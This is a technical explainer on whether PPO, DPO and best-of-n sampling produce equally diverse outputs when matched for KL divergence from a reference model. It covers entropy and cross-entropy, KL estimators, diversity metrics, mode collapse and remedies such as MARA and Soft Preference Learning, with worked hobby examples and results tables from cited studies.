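# Output diversity of PPO, DPO and best-of-n sampling at matched KL divergence

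## What does it mean to compare PPO, DPO and best-of-n at equal KL divergence?

A large language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and answers by drawing one response from that distribution. Preference training shifts those probabilities towards the responses people prefer. It usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Preference training makes answers better on average, but often more alike. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) found that it substantially narrowed the range of responses a model gave to the same input.

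Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write responses, scores them and reinforces the good ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses that people have already ranked. Best-of-n sampling has the model write n responses and a scorer pick one, with no training. Each method shifts the output away from that of the reference model, the model from which preference training starts, and researchers usually express the size of the shift as a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The size matters when comparing diversity, since a method may keep answers varied only because it has barely changed the output. In that case, a gentler run of another method might have kept them just as varied.

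### The objective the methods share

Suppose a reference model answers the prompt "Suggest a hobby for someone who has just retired" with gardening, choir singing, chess or painting, each a quarter of the time. A reward model, a separate network that predicts which responses people will prefer, scores these answers 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the reference model's average reward is 1.5. A model that always answered "gardening" would have an average reward of 3, but it would never suggest the other three hobbies.

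Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the usual compromise between reward and distance as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y a response, r the reward, π the model in training and π_ref the reference model. The coefficient β (beta) sets how much reward the model must gain to justify each unit of distance. The distance itself is

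$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{y}\pi(y\mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

which is the log of how much likelier the trained model makes a response, averaged over the responses that the trained model gives. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A model that splits its answers evenly between gardening and the choir gives each at twice its old probability, so its KL is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Always answering "gardening" costs ln 4, or 1.39 nats.

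| Model | Average reward | KL (nats) | Objective at β = 1 | Objective at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1.5 | 0 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| Half gardening, half choir | 2.5 | 0.69 | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Always gardening | 3.0 | 1.39 | 1.61 | 2.31 |

At β = 1 the model with two answers wins, and at β = 0.5 the model with one answer does.

This is the reverse KL, because the average is over the trained model's own responses, and it is what people in the field mean by an unqualified "KL". The forward KL inverts the ratio inside the log and averages over the reference model's responses. It is infinite for both trained models in the table because each assigns zero probability to some answers that the reference model gives.

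Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the model's output close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves diversity by keeping the model from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The second reason holds only if limiting KL also limits the loss of diversity.

### How PPO works

PPO first needs a reward model, which scores responses. Annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the reward model so that the probability of preferring one response over another is σ(r₁ − r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the two responses' scores and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. This is called the Bradley–Terry model. Scores of 3 for gardening and 2 for the choir imply that annotators prefer gardening in 73% of comparisons.

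Training then runs in a loop. The model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and the trainer subtracts β times the log ratio between the current model and the reference model. The trainer then estimates the advantage, which is how much better the response did than expected. The expectation comes from the value function, another learned component. Finally, the trainer adjusts the model so that tokens (the word pieces a model writes in) with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely. In OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, training took a million rounds, each consisting of one summary and its reward, with a KL penalty towards the supervised model.

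The adjustment is where the "proximal" in the name comes in. Let ρ be the probability of a token under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the sample, and Â the advantage. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise the average of

$$\min\big(\rho\,\hat{A},\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}\big)$$

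If ε is 0.2 and a good token starts an update with a probability of 0.10, raising it above 0.12 adds nothing more to the objective. The objective uses the smaller of the clipped and unclipped terms, so it is a pessimistic estimate of the gain. *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes clipping as an approximation to a trust region, a hard limit on the size of each step, that takes little compute. PPO restrains the model in two ways, only one of which concerns the reference model. Clipping limits how far the model moves from its state just before each update, so many small clipped steps can still carry it many nats from where it began.

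GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which many laboratories now use for reasoning models, is closely related to PPO but has no value function. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) compute the advantage of a response as its reward minus the average reward of a group of responses to the same prompt. If two of four attempts at a maths problem are right and get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0, the right ones have an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones −0.5. If all four are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

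### How DPO works

DPO aims at the same objective and skips both the reward model and the sampling loop. The derivation starts from a known result, that the model which maximises the objective has a closed form: the reference model's probabilities, multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled to sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues turn this round and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

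The normalising constant Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and no one can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. What remains is a probability of preference in terms of the two language models alone, and its negative logarithm is the DPO loss, where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the rejected one:

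$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose an annotator preferred gardening to chess, and training has so far doubled the probability of gardening and halved that of chess. The two log ratios are +0.69 and −0.69. The model's implied probability that gardening beats chess is 80% at β = 1 but only 53% at β = 0.1. The log ratios must differ by 2 nats at β = 1 and by 20 nats at β = 0.1 to express the full reward gap of 2 between those answers, so a small β lets a DPO model move far from the reference model. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with more weight on pairs the model currently ranks wrongly.

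The DPO loss contains log ratios only for responses in the dataset, whereas the KL divergence is an average of log ratios over responses sampled from the trained model. So β does not directly set the KL divergence of a DPO model, and measuring it requires sampling from the model after training.

The original form of DPO is offline, meaning it trains on responses and rankings collected before training begins. PPO and GRPO are online because they train on fresh samples from the current model. The DPO loss works with either approach. Lanchantin and colleagues also ran DPO online, refreshing the model that writes the responses after every update, and semi-online, refreshing it every five, ten or a hundred updates.

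### How best-of-n works

Best-of-n draws n responses from the reference model, scores them all and returns the one with the highest reward. Its only setting is n. In the example with four hobbies, best-of-2 returns gardening whenever either draw produces it, which happens 44% of the time. It returns the choir 31% of the time, chess 19% and painting 6%. The average reward rises from 1.5 to about 2.1, at a KL divergence of 0.17 nats. A larger n increases both the reward and the KL divergence, and a simple formula relates n to the KL divergence.

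Best-of-n requires whoever runs the model to generate n responses to each prompt. Kirk and colleagues used n = 16. Rafailov and colleagues went up to 128 in a dialogue task, where further samples stopped helping, and they call the method computationally impractical even for moderate n. It is still useful to researchers because it separates the effect of the reward model from the effect of training against that reward model.

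### Measuring the distance

Computing KL exactly would require summing over every possible text, so researchers estimate it from samples. A short piece of code in Lambert's *Lecture 10*, from a course on post-training, generates a response with the trained model, sums the log probabilities of its tokens under each of the two models, and subtracts one sum from the other. The estimate is the average of this difference over many responses and prompts.

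The estimate is right on average but noisy. A single response contributes a negative number whenever the reference model gives it a higher probability than the trained model does, so a small sample can produce a negative estimate even though the true KL is never negative. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured this noise on GPT-2, a small model that they had trained with DPO to write positive film reviews. The KL was 6.76 nats, so the trained model gave its own reviews roughly 860 times the probability that the reference model gave them (as a geometric average). With one response for each of 512 prompts, the plain estimate had a standard deviation of 0.16. A popular alternative that can never go negative did much worse, giving an estimate of 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. Their own estimator, which computes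 the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in the sampled text and adds up the results, had a standard deviation of 0.11.

The choice of estimator matters because an estimate with a spread of 2.54 around a true KL of 6.76 would be too noisy to support a claim that two models have equal KL.

The unit of text over which KL is reported also varies. The KL of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' contributions, but some researchers report the mean per token. A model that averages 0.05 nats per token has a total KL of 5 nats if its responses are 100 tokens long and 15 nats if they are 300, so two models can match on one measure and differ threefold on the other. Rafailov and colleagues use the sum, as does the KL term in the objective.

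### The reward–KL frontier

Reward and KL both change during a training run, so researchers describe a method by plotting measurements from many runs. Rafailov and colleagues did this for a task in which the model continues a film review and a sentiment classifier serves as the true reward. They varied how conservative each method was (a target KL of 3, 6, 9 or 12 for PPO, and a β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO), for 22 runs across all the methods they tested. Every 100 training steps, they measured the model's average reward and its average KL per response, then plotted reward against KL. The reward–KL frontier is the upper edge of a method's points, the highest reward it reached at each KL. Readers can compare the frontiers at a fixed KL, such as 5 nats, to see which method reached the highest reward, or at a fixed reward to see how many nats each method needed.

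In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) treat KL divergence, rather than training steps or computing time, as the budget because the methods differ so much in what they compute. Online methods require sampling and a separate reward model, which offline methods do not need, but every method produces a model at a measurable KL from the starting model. Matching the coefficient β is not enough, because β sets a penalty on each sample in PPO but scales log ratios in DPO, so the same value can give different KLs. Treating KL as a budget also helps explain over-optimisation, the tendency of true quality to fall again when a model has moved too far in pursuit of an imperfect reward.

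Lambert describes how the first project to train language models on human feedback chose a target KL and used a controller to adjust β to reach it. If the target was 6 nats and the model had drifted to 9, the controller raised β by 2% at that step and kept raising it until the KL fell back to the target. Runs with different random seeds therefore ended at the same KL and could be compared. Practitioners have since moved to a small fixed β, and several recent recipes have no KL penalty, including GLM-5 and Kimi K3, according to Lambert. Such runs can still be compared at equal KL if the trainers log it, as they did in a GRPO run with β at zero that Lambert also shows.

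One weakness of frontiers is that they depend on how many settings were tried and how each method was implemented. Tang and colleagues plotted one hyperparameter setting for their online method but pooled a whole sweep for the offline one, so the offline method had more chances to have a point on the frontier. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the plain estimate of the KL gradient and 18 with their less noisy estimate, using the same algorithm and range of β, and 76% of the points on the joint frontier came from the less noisy version. A gap between the published frontiers of PPO and DPO could therefore come from the methods themselves or from how carefully each was tuned and implemented.

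### Measures of variety

The frontier has reward on its vertical axis. The comparison of interest puts diversity there, and diversity has no single definition.

Entropy is the diversity measure mathematically closest to KL. The entropy of a model's responses to a prompt is the average of −log π(y | x) over the responses it gives. In the hobby example, the reference model has an entropy of 1.39 nats, the model with two answers 0.69, and the model that always says "gardening" zero. (Entropy falls by exactly the KL here only because the four answers started out equally likely.) Token entropy applies the same formula to the choice of the next token, averaged over positions in the text. In *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, O'Mahony and colleagues (2024) distinguish the diversity of token predictions from that of finished outputs, and they found that supervised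 and reward-based training affected the two differently. Entropy also ignores meaning. A model that alternates between "Try gardening" and "Take up gardening" has an entropy of 0.69 nats, even though both answers express the same idea. For best-of-n, entropy can't be computed from the network's token probabilities alone, because those are still the reference model's probabilities before any selection.

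Other measures therefore work on samples of text. Measures of wording diversity count n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words or tokens. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams divided by the total number of n-grams. "Try gardening" and "Try painting" contain four words, three of them different, so their distinct-1 is 0.75. Longer texts score lower because they repeat common words. Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) corrects for this by dividing the number of different n-grams by the number that random draws from the vocabulary would produce. Ten random draws from a vocabulary of ten words yield about 6.5 different words on average, so a ten-word text with six different words has an EAD of 0.92 and a distinct-1 of 0.6. Self-BLEU measures how many of each response's n-grams also occur in the other responses, then averages the results. Identical responses get the highest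 score, so a high score means low diversity.

Diversity of meaning is normally measured with sentence embeddings, the standard tool for comparing what texts mean. An embedding is a list of numbers that a network such as Sentence-BERT assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. "Try gardening" should therefore lie closer to "Grow some plants", though they share no words, than to "Try chess". Embedding distance is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs of responses. The Vendi score converts the same similarities into an effective number of distinct responses, calculated as the exponential of the entropy of the similarity matrix's eigenvalues. It ranges from 1, when all the responses are identical, to the number of responses, when no two are similar. For example, a set of four responses scores 2 if it contains two copies each of two completely dissimilar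 responses.

Two texts can also be about the same topic but make opposing claims, like "Chess is a good hobby for a retired person" and "Chess is a poor hobby for a retired person". Researchers detect this with a natural language inference (NLI) classifier, which predicts whether one statement entails another, contradicts it or does neither. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses a version of NLI diversity that is near 0 when the responses entail one another, near 1 when they are logically unrelated and above 1 when contradictions outweigh entailments. A high score can be hard to interpret. Karouzos and colleagues found a model that still contradicted itself across samples on contested topics, but they could not tell whether its responses reflected several viewpoints or were merely incoherent.

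In slides on their study, Kirk and Mediratta label EAD, Sentence-BERT distance and NLI as measures of form, content and logic, respectively. These measures can move in opposite directions. Karouzos and colleagues followed the Olmo 3 model family through every stage of post-training, sampling 16 responses per prompt with the same settings throughout. On a story-writing task, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 in one line of models while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The final model used more varied words but told more similar stories, so a study that reported only EAD would have found a gain in diversity.

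These scores are widely used, but it is less clear how well any of them matches a human reader's sense of variety. Kirk and colleagues cite tests by Tevet and Berant from 2021 as evidence that their measures align well with human judgement. Karouzos and colleagues cite the same work for the finding that automatic measures fall short of human judgement, which is compatible with the first claim.

Every text-based measure also depends on which responses are scored together. Kirk and colleagues drew 16 responses to each of 500 inputs. They measured per-input diversity by scoring the 16 responses to each input and averaging over inputs, and across-input diversity by taking one response from each input and scoring the 500 together. A model that gives one fixed, fitting answer to each question has no per-input diversity but may have high across-input diversity. Opening every reply with the same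 pleasantries lowers across-input diversity, even if the replies to any one question differ. KL is an average of distances for single prompts, so per-input diversity is its natural counterpart, while across-input diversity also depends on the mix of prompts.

### The question in exact form

Kirk and colleagues set β at 0.05 for their PPO summarisation models and n at 16 for best-of-n. They chose both values from earlier practice and to balance performance against its drawbacks. That is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the resulting outputs were equally far from the reference model. A comparison at matched KL would remove that doubt. All three methods would use the same reference model, prompts and source of preferences. Since n must be a whole number, the simplest approach would be to fix n, work out its KL, and then look for PPO and DPO checkpoints with the same KL in nats, summed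 over the response and averaged over the prompts. Each method would then supply the same number of responses per prompt at the same sampling temperature. For best-of-n with n = 16, producing 16 responses per prompt would take 256 draws. The comparison would then show which method's responses have higher entropy, and which differ more in wording, meaning and logic.

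## Does equal KL divergence imply equal diversity?

Equal KL divergence from the reference model guarantees equal diversity only when two models are optimized for the same reward and each has the lowest KL divergence possible for the reward it achieves. Otherwise, models with equal KL divergence can differ widely in how varied their answers are. In an example below with four possible answers, two models both have a KL divergence of 0.69 nats, but one has an entropy of zero and the other 1.04 nats.

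### The optimum that PPO and DPO share

Written out in full, the optimum from which DPO is derived is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)}{Z(x)}$$

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, derive this by rewriting the objective as

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

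The first term on the right is the same for every model. The KL in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum.

In the earlier hobby example, the reference model gives four answers equally often. At β = 1, the optimal policy answers gardening 64% of the time, the choir 24%, chess 9% and painting 3%. Its average reward is 2.49 at a KL of 0.44 nats, so its objective is 2.05, compared with 1.81 for the model that split its answers evenly between gardening and the choir.

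PPO and DPO are both meant to reach π*. If both reached it for the same reward and β, they would produce the same model, so their outputs would be equally diverse by any measure.

Any other model with at least as much reward as π* must have a larger KL, since otherwise it would equal or beat π* on the objective. Pan, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity*, derive the same formula by minimising KL subject to a floor on the average reward. The optima for different values of β therefore form the ideal reward–KL frontier, with one model at each point. If PPO and DPO were both on that frontier at 5 nats, they would produce the same model, even if their developers had chosen different values of β. A gap in diversity at equal KL means that at least one method is below the frontier or that the two are maximising different rewards.

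With unlimited comparisons, PPO's reward model and DPO's implicit reward would agree up to a constant for each prompt. With a finite dataset, two networks can fit the same comparisons but score new responses differently. Under DPO, the probabilities of responses outside the dataset depend on how the network generalises. Training can push some of them towards zero, so the forward KL has no upper limit.

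Training may also stop before it reaches the optimum. The rewritten objective implies that a model's KL from π* equals the gap between its objective value and the maximum, divided by β. At β = 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used for PPO, a gap of only 0.1 in reward leaves the model 2 nats from the optimum. Two runs can therefore have almost the same objective value and still give quite different sets of answers.

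### Splitting KL into entropy and cross-entropy

The reverse KL is a difference between two quantities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})-H(\pi)$$

KL divergence equals H(π, π_ref) − H(π), where H(π) is the trained model's entropy and H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π_ref(y | x) over the trained model's responses. The cross-entropy is high when the trained model gives answers that the reference model would rarely give. KL determines entropy exactly only if the reference model gives each of its N possible answers equally often, because the cross-entropy is then log N for every model that gives only those answers.

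Suppose the reference model instead assigns probabilities of 0.5 to gardening, 0.25 to the choir and 0.125 each to chess and painting. Model A always outputs "gardening". Model B never outputs it and doubles the probability of each other answer.

| Model | Gardening | Choir | Chess | Painting | Cross-entropy | Entropy | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 1.21 | 1.21 | 0 |
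| A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.04 | 0.69 |

Both models give each of their answers at twice the reference probability, so both have a KL divergence of ln 2 from the reference. Model A has lost all its entropy, while model B has lost about a seventh.

The reward determines which model is on the frontier. If gardening gets a reward of 1 and the other three answers get 0, the optimum approaches model A as β approaches zero, while model B gets zero reward at the same KL. If these rewards are swapped, the optimum approaches model B and model A gets zero. So a method that gets more reward at the same KL can have either lower or higher entropy than the other method.

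The two cases would look the same on a reward–KL plot. In both, the reference model has an average reward of 0.5, and the frontier rises along the same curve to a reward of 1 at 0.69 nats. A reward of 0.9 requires a KL divergence of 0.37 nats. But the optimal model at that point has an entropy of 0.43 nats if gardening is the good answer and 1.26 nats if the other three are. The second figure is higher than the reference model's entropy, so a model can become more varied as it moves away from its reference.

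The change in entropy is the change in cross-entropy minus the KL. Preferences that favour answers the reference model already tends to give lower the cross-entropy, so entropy falls by more than the KL. Preferences for less usual answers raise the cross-entropy, which offsets some of the fall in entropy. The entropy therefore can't be determined from a study that reports KL without cross-entropy.

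KL divergence constrains diversity of meaning even less. Suppose a reference model has eight equally likely responses, two phrasings for each of the four hobbies. One trained model keeps both phrasings of gardening, and another keeps one phrasing of gardening and one of the choir. If each model gives its two responses equal probability, both have a KL divergence of 1.39 nats from the reference and an entropy of 0.69 nats, but the first covers only one hobby and the second covers two.

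### Objectives that specify a narrow target

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that common settings make the optimum itself narrow, so that even a perfect optimiser would produce mode collapse, in which a model settles on one or a few responses when others are just as good. In the 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, they add that this holds "regardless of the policy optimization algorithm used". Researchers often treat mode collapse as a failure of training instead.

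The argument rests on the ratio between the probabilities of two responses at the optimum, where the normalising constant cancels:

$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{r(y_1)-r(y_2)}{\beta}$$

If the reference model finds two responses equally likely, the ratio of their probabilities under the optimal policy grows exponentially with the difference in their rewards divided by β. When β is 0.001, which the paper describes as common, a reward advantage of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as the other. Few people would notice a difference of 0.1 on a reward model's scale, but the optimal policy would almost never produce the lower-scoring response.

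If the two rewards are equal, the second term vanishes and the responses keep the ratio they had under the reference model. This is usual in mathematics training, where all correct answers earn the same reward. A correct method that was 15 times rarer than another correct method under the reference model is still 15 times rarer at the optimum, whatever the value of β.

When two responses differ in both reward and reference probability, which one is more likely under the optimum depends on β. In one simulation, the more common response had a reference probability of about 1.7% and a reward of 0.75, and the rarer one had about 0.26% and a reward of 1. The formula gives them equal probability at β ≈ 0.13. The optimum favoured the common response at β = 0.15 and the rarer, higher-reward one at β = 0.10. In a case like this, variety peaks at an intermediate KL, so the result of comparing two methods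 at a single KL could depend on which KL the researcher picks.

An older explanation for collapse is the direction of the KL. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode seeking" and forward KL as "mass covering". For example, when fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL places the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. This contrast motivated f-DPO, a variant of DPO that replaces reverse KL with other divergences. Its measured entropies are in the next section.

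GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the contrast arises because a bell curve cannot have two peaks. When they repeated the fit with a distribution that can, minimizing either direction of KL recovered both peaks. They also showed that the optimal policy under a forward-KL penalty is proportional to π_ref(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant above the highest reward. Like the reverse-KL optimum, this policy keeps equally rewarded responses in the same ratio as under π_ref. Switching to a forward-KL penalty therefore changes the target distribution but does not guarantee that it is broad.

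Their reply is convincing about the optimum but less complete about training, as one of their experiments suggests. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number. Nearly every run with an ordinary KL penalty came to produce only one of them. Most runs settled on 1, which the starting model already preferred, so a few apparently settled on 2. But with equal rewards the optimum keeps the starting ratio of 1s to 2s at every β, so it cannot explain why runs ended at opposite answers. Some of the collapse must have come from the training process, probably from early luck in sampling that later updates reinforced. That part could well differ between PPO and DPO even if their targets are identical.

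The proposed remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the optimal policy gives all good responses the same probability. The trainer picks a reward threshold for a good response. The anchor is the good response with the highest probability under the reference model. Every other good response receives the anchor's reward plus β times the log of the ratio between the anchor's reference probability and its own. This bonus exactly cancels the differences in reference probability among good responses. In the experiment with 1s and 2s, many MARA runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

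On open-ended questions, the gain was mostly in wording and in the number of distinct answers. Starting from Qwen3-1.7B, the forward-KL version of MARA produced 4.62 functionally distinct answers on average, against 4.01 before training and 3.88 for RLOO, another online policy-gradient method. Its EAD was 0.57, against 0.41 before training and 0.51 for RLOO. Responses still became more alike in meaning, even though MARA evens out the probabilities of good responses. Embedding diversity fell from 0.220 before training to 0.193 with the forward-KL version, about the same as RLOO's 0.192, and to 0.186 with the reverse-KL version.

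Other papers describe the same mathematics differently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a proof that a KL penalty "prevents mode collapse", because the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every answer the reference model can give. That is true, but a nonzero probability can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, and an answer that unlikely will never be sampled in practice. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure to collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty counteracts but only with careful tuning. Its proposed fix divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that outcomes end up with probabilities proportional to their rewards. *SAGE* (2026) instead reshapes the reference distribution inside the KL term, and its abstract reports gains on mathematics benchmarks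 both in single attempts and in the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds.

These remedies complicate a comparison at matched KL because changing the reward or the reference distribution changes the optimum. KL from the original reference model then no longer measures how efficiently the method optimized its own objective.

### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, begin by showing how the KL-penalised optimum amplifies majority preferences. If 80% of annotators prefer one response to another, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two a reward gap of ln 4. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability, their log-odds under the optimal policy at β = 0.1 are ten times that gap. The policy then produces the majority's choice over the other 99.9999% of the time.

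Slocum and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the KL regulariser. That is slightly misleading, since their own formula raises the majority's share to the power 1/β, and a stronger KL penalty would therefore sharpen it less. Their more useful point is that a KL penalty ties two things together. It rewards entropy and discourages responses that the reference model finds unlikely, both with the same weight β. A developer who wants more variety can raise β, but only by also pulling the model back towards the reference. Their method, Soft Preference Learning (SPL), gives each part its own coefficient:

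$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)]+\alpha H(\pi)-\beta H(\pi,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Setting α equal to β restores the usual objective. To find the optimum in general, write everything as a single average over the model's responses, of r + β log π_ref − α log π. Dividing by α gives a constant minus the KL from π to the distribution below, by the same step as before, so the maximum is at

$$\pi_{\text{SPL}}\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\beta/\alpha}\,\exp(r/\alpha)\;=\;\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)\big)^{\beta/\alpha}\;\propto\;(\pi^*)^{\beta/\alpha}$$

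So the SPL optimum is the standard optimum with every response's probability raised to the power β/α, then rescaled to sum to 1. This is equivalent to applying a sampling temperature of α/β to whole responses rather than to individual tokens. GX-Chen and colleagues derive an equivalent formula for a KL penalty with an added entropy bonus.

SPL's effect differs from that of raising β. Suppose all four answers in the skewed hobby example earn the same reward. The standard optimum is then the reference model at any β. SPL with α/β = 2 instead gives the answers probabilities of 37%, 26%, 18% and 18%, which raises the entropy from 1.21 to 1.34 nats at a KL divergence of 0.04 from the reference model.

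Temperature over whole responses also differs from the ordinary temperature setting, which flattens the distribution for each token separately. Suppose a model gives answer A 40% of the time. Otherwise it begins with a different word, then continues to answer B 70% of the time and answer C 30% of the time. B is the most likely answer overall, at 42%. At a token temperature of 2, B falls to 33% and A rises to 45%, which reverses their order. A temperature over whole responses always preserves the order. Token temperature also raises the chance of a nonsensical token at every step, and this risk accumulates over a long response. One of the paper's sample stories, written by a DPO model at a token temperature of 1.4, begins with a doctor at an airport and ends in fragments of code.

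Slocum and colleagues tested SPL with a version that needs no separate reward model. Its loss is that of DPO with the two coefficients separated:

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

In the first experiment, they trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on human preferences between chat responses, fixing β at 0.1 and varying α/β from 1 to 11, without holding KL constant. They compared these models with a DPO model at token temperatures from 1 to 1.5, drawing 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. Three measures of quality and three of diversity gave nine trade-off curves. SPL beat DPO with plain temperature scaling on all nine, and on six it also beat DPO combined with sampling rules that discard unlikely tokens. One quality measure was cross-entropy under the reference model. Subtracting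 a model's entropy from this would give its KL, but the plots did not include entropy, because they measured diversity with embedding distances and ratings by a language model.

In a second experiment, models had up to 128 attempts at each school or competition mathematics problem, and a problem counted as solved if any attempt was right. Slocum and colleagues call this best-of-N, but correct attempts were identified using the answer key rather than a reward model. The table gives the percentage solved with 128 attempts on two standard benchmarks.

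| Model | GSM8K, hard | MATH, hard | GSM8K, medium |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.8 | 28.0 | 85.3 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.1 | 54.1 | 30.6 | 80.2 |
| DPO, token temperature 1.2 | 21.7 | 21.3 | 63.9 |
| SPL, α/β = 1.1 | 58.3 | 29.2 | 81.1 |
| SPL, α/β = 1.2 | 43.1 | 31.9 | 74.4 |

Variety helped on hard problems but hurt on medium ones. Even on the hard GSM8K problems, plain DPO did slightly better with a single attempt, at 1.4% against 1.2% for the milder SPL setting. The best setting differed between benchmarks, and α/β = 1.2 was worse than plain DPO on hard GSM8K problems. With min-p sampling, which discards tokens far less likely than the top candidate, DPO did best on the hard GSM8K problems and SPL did best on the hard MATH problems. SPL therefore has a fairly modest advantage over a well-chosen sampling rule, at least at mild temperatures.

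### A second test of SPL

Pan and colleagues used SPL as a baseline in 2026. They trained two Qwen and two Llama models on a public preference dataset, sampled 16 responses to each chat question in MT-Bench, and had GPT-4o score their quality out of ten. Their diversity score averages measures of vocabulary, meaning and syntax. The baseline they label RLHF was trained offline with β at 0.01 and appears to be ordinary DPO. Each cell below gives diversity, then quality.

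| Training | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.3 / 6.00 | 37.3 / 7.78 | 41.3 / 5.32 | 39.5 / 7.67 |
| "RLHF" baseline | 40.4 / 6.30 | 37.0 / 7.90 | 41.8 / 5.68 | 38.0 / 7.80 |
| SPL | 42.7 / 6.29 | 40.8 / 7.82 | 43.6 / 5.15 | 37.2 / 6.71 |
| QEMPO-KL | 42.5 / 6.43 | 38.3 / 7.96 | 44.1 / 5.55 | 39.7 / 7.31 |
| QEMPO | 42.9 / 6.54 | 38.7 / 7.92 | 43.8 / 5.82 | 39.2 / 7.84 |

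SPL worked on the Qwen models, and on the larger one it produced the most diverse outputs of any method. On the smaller Llama model it increased diversity but reduced quality below that of the untrained model. On the larger Llama model it reduced both, with quality falling by almost a point.

Pan and colleagues attribute this instability to SPL's separation of entropy from cross-entropy. That explanation is hard to accept because the offline loss of their own QEMPO-KL can be rearranged into SPL's. The coefficients they chose for QEMPO-KL correspond to α = 0.014 and β = 0.01, or a whole-response temperature of 1.4. The SPL and QEMPO-KL rows therefore differ in their settings or implementation, not in the form of the loss. Pan and colleagues do not report α and β for their SPL runs, or the KL for any model. A fairer reading is that this kind of loss is sensitive to its coefficients, and that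 settings that work for one family of models can fail on another.

QEMPO-KL also illustrates how little freedom there is to choose a model on the ideal frontier. Pan and colleagues define it as the model with the highest entropy among those with at least the reward of the standard optimum and at most its KL. Only the standard optimum meets both conditions, since any other model with that much reward has a larger KL. The model given by their formula has higher entropy than the standard optimum when the two use the same coefficients, but it must have a lower reward or a larger KL.

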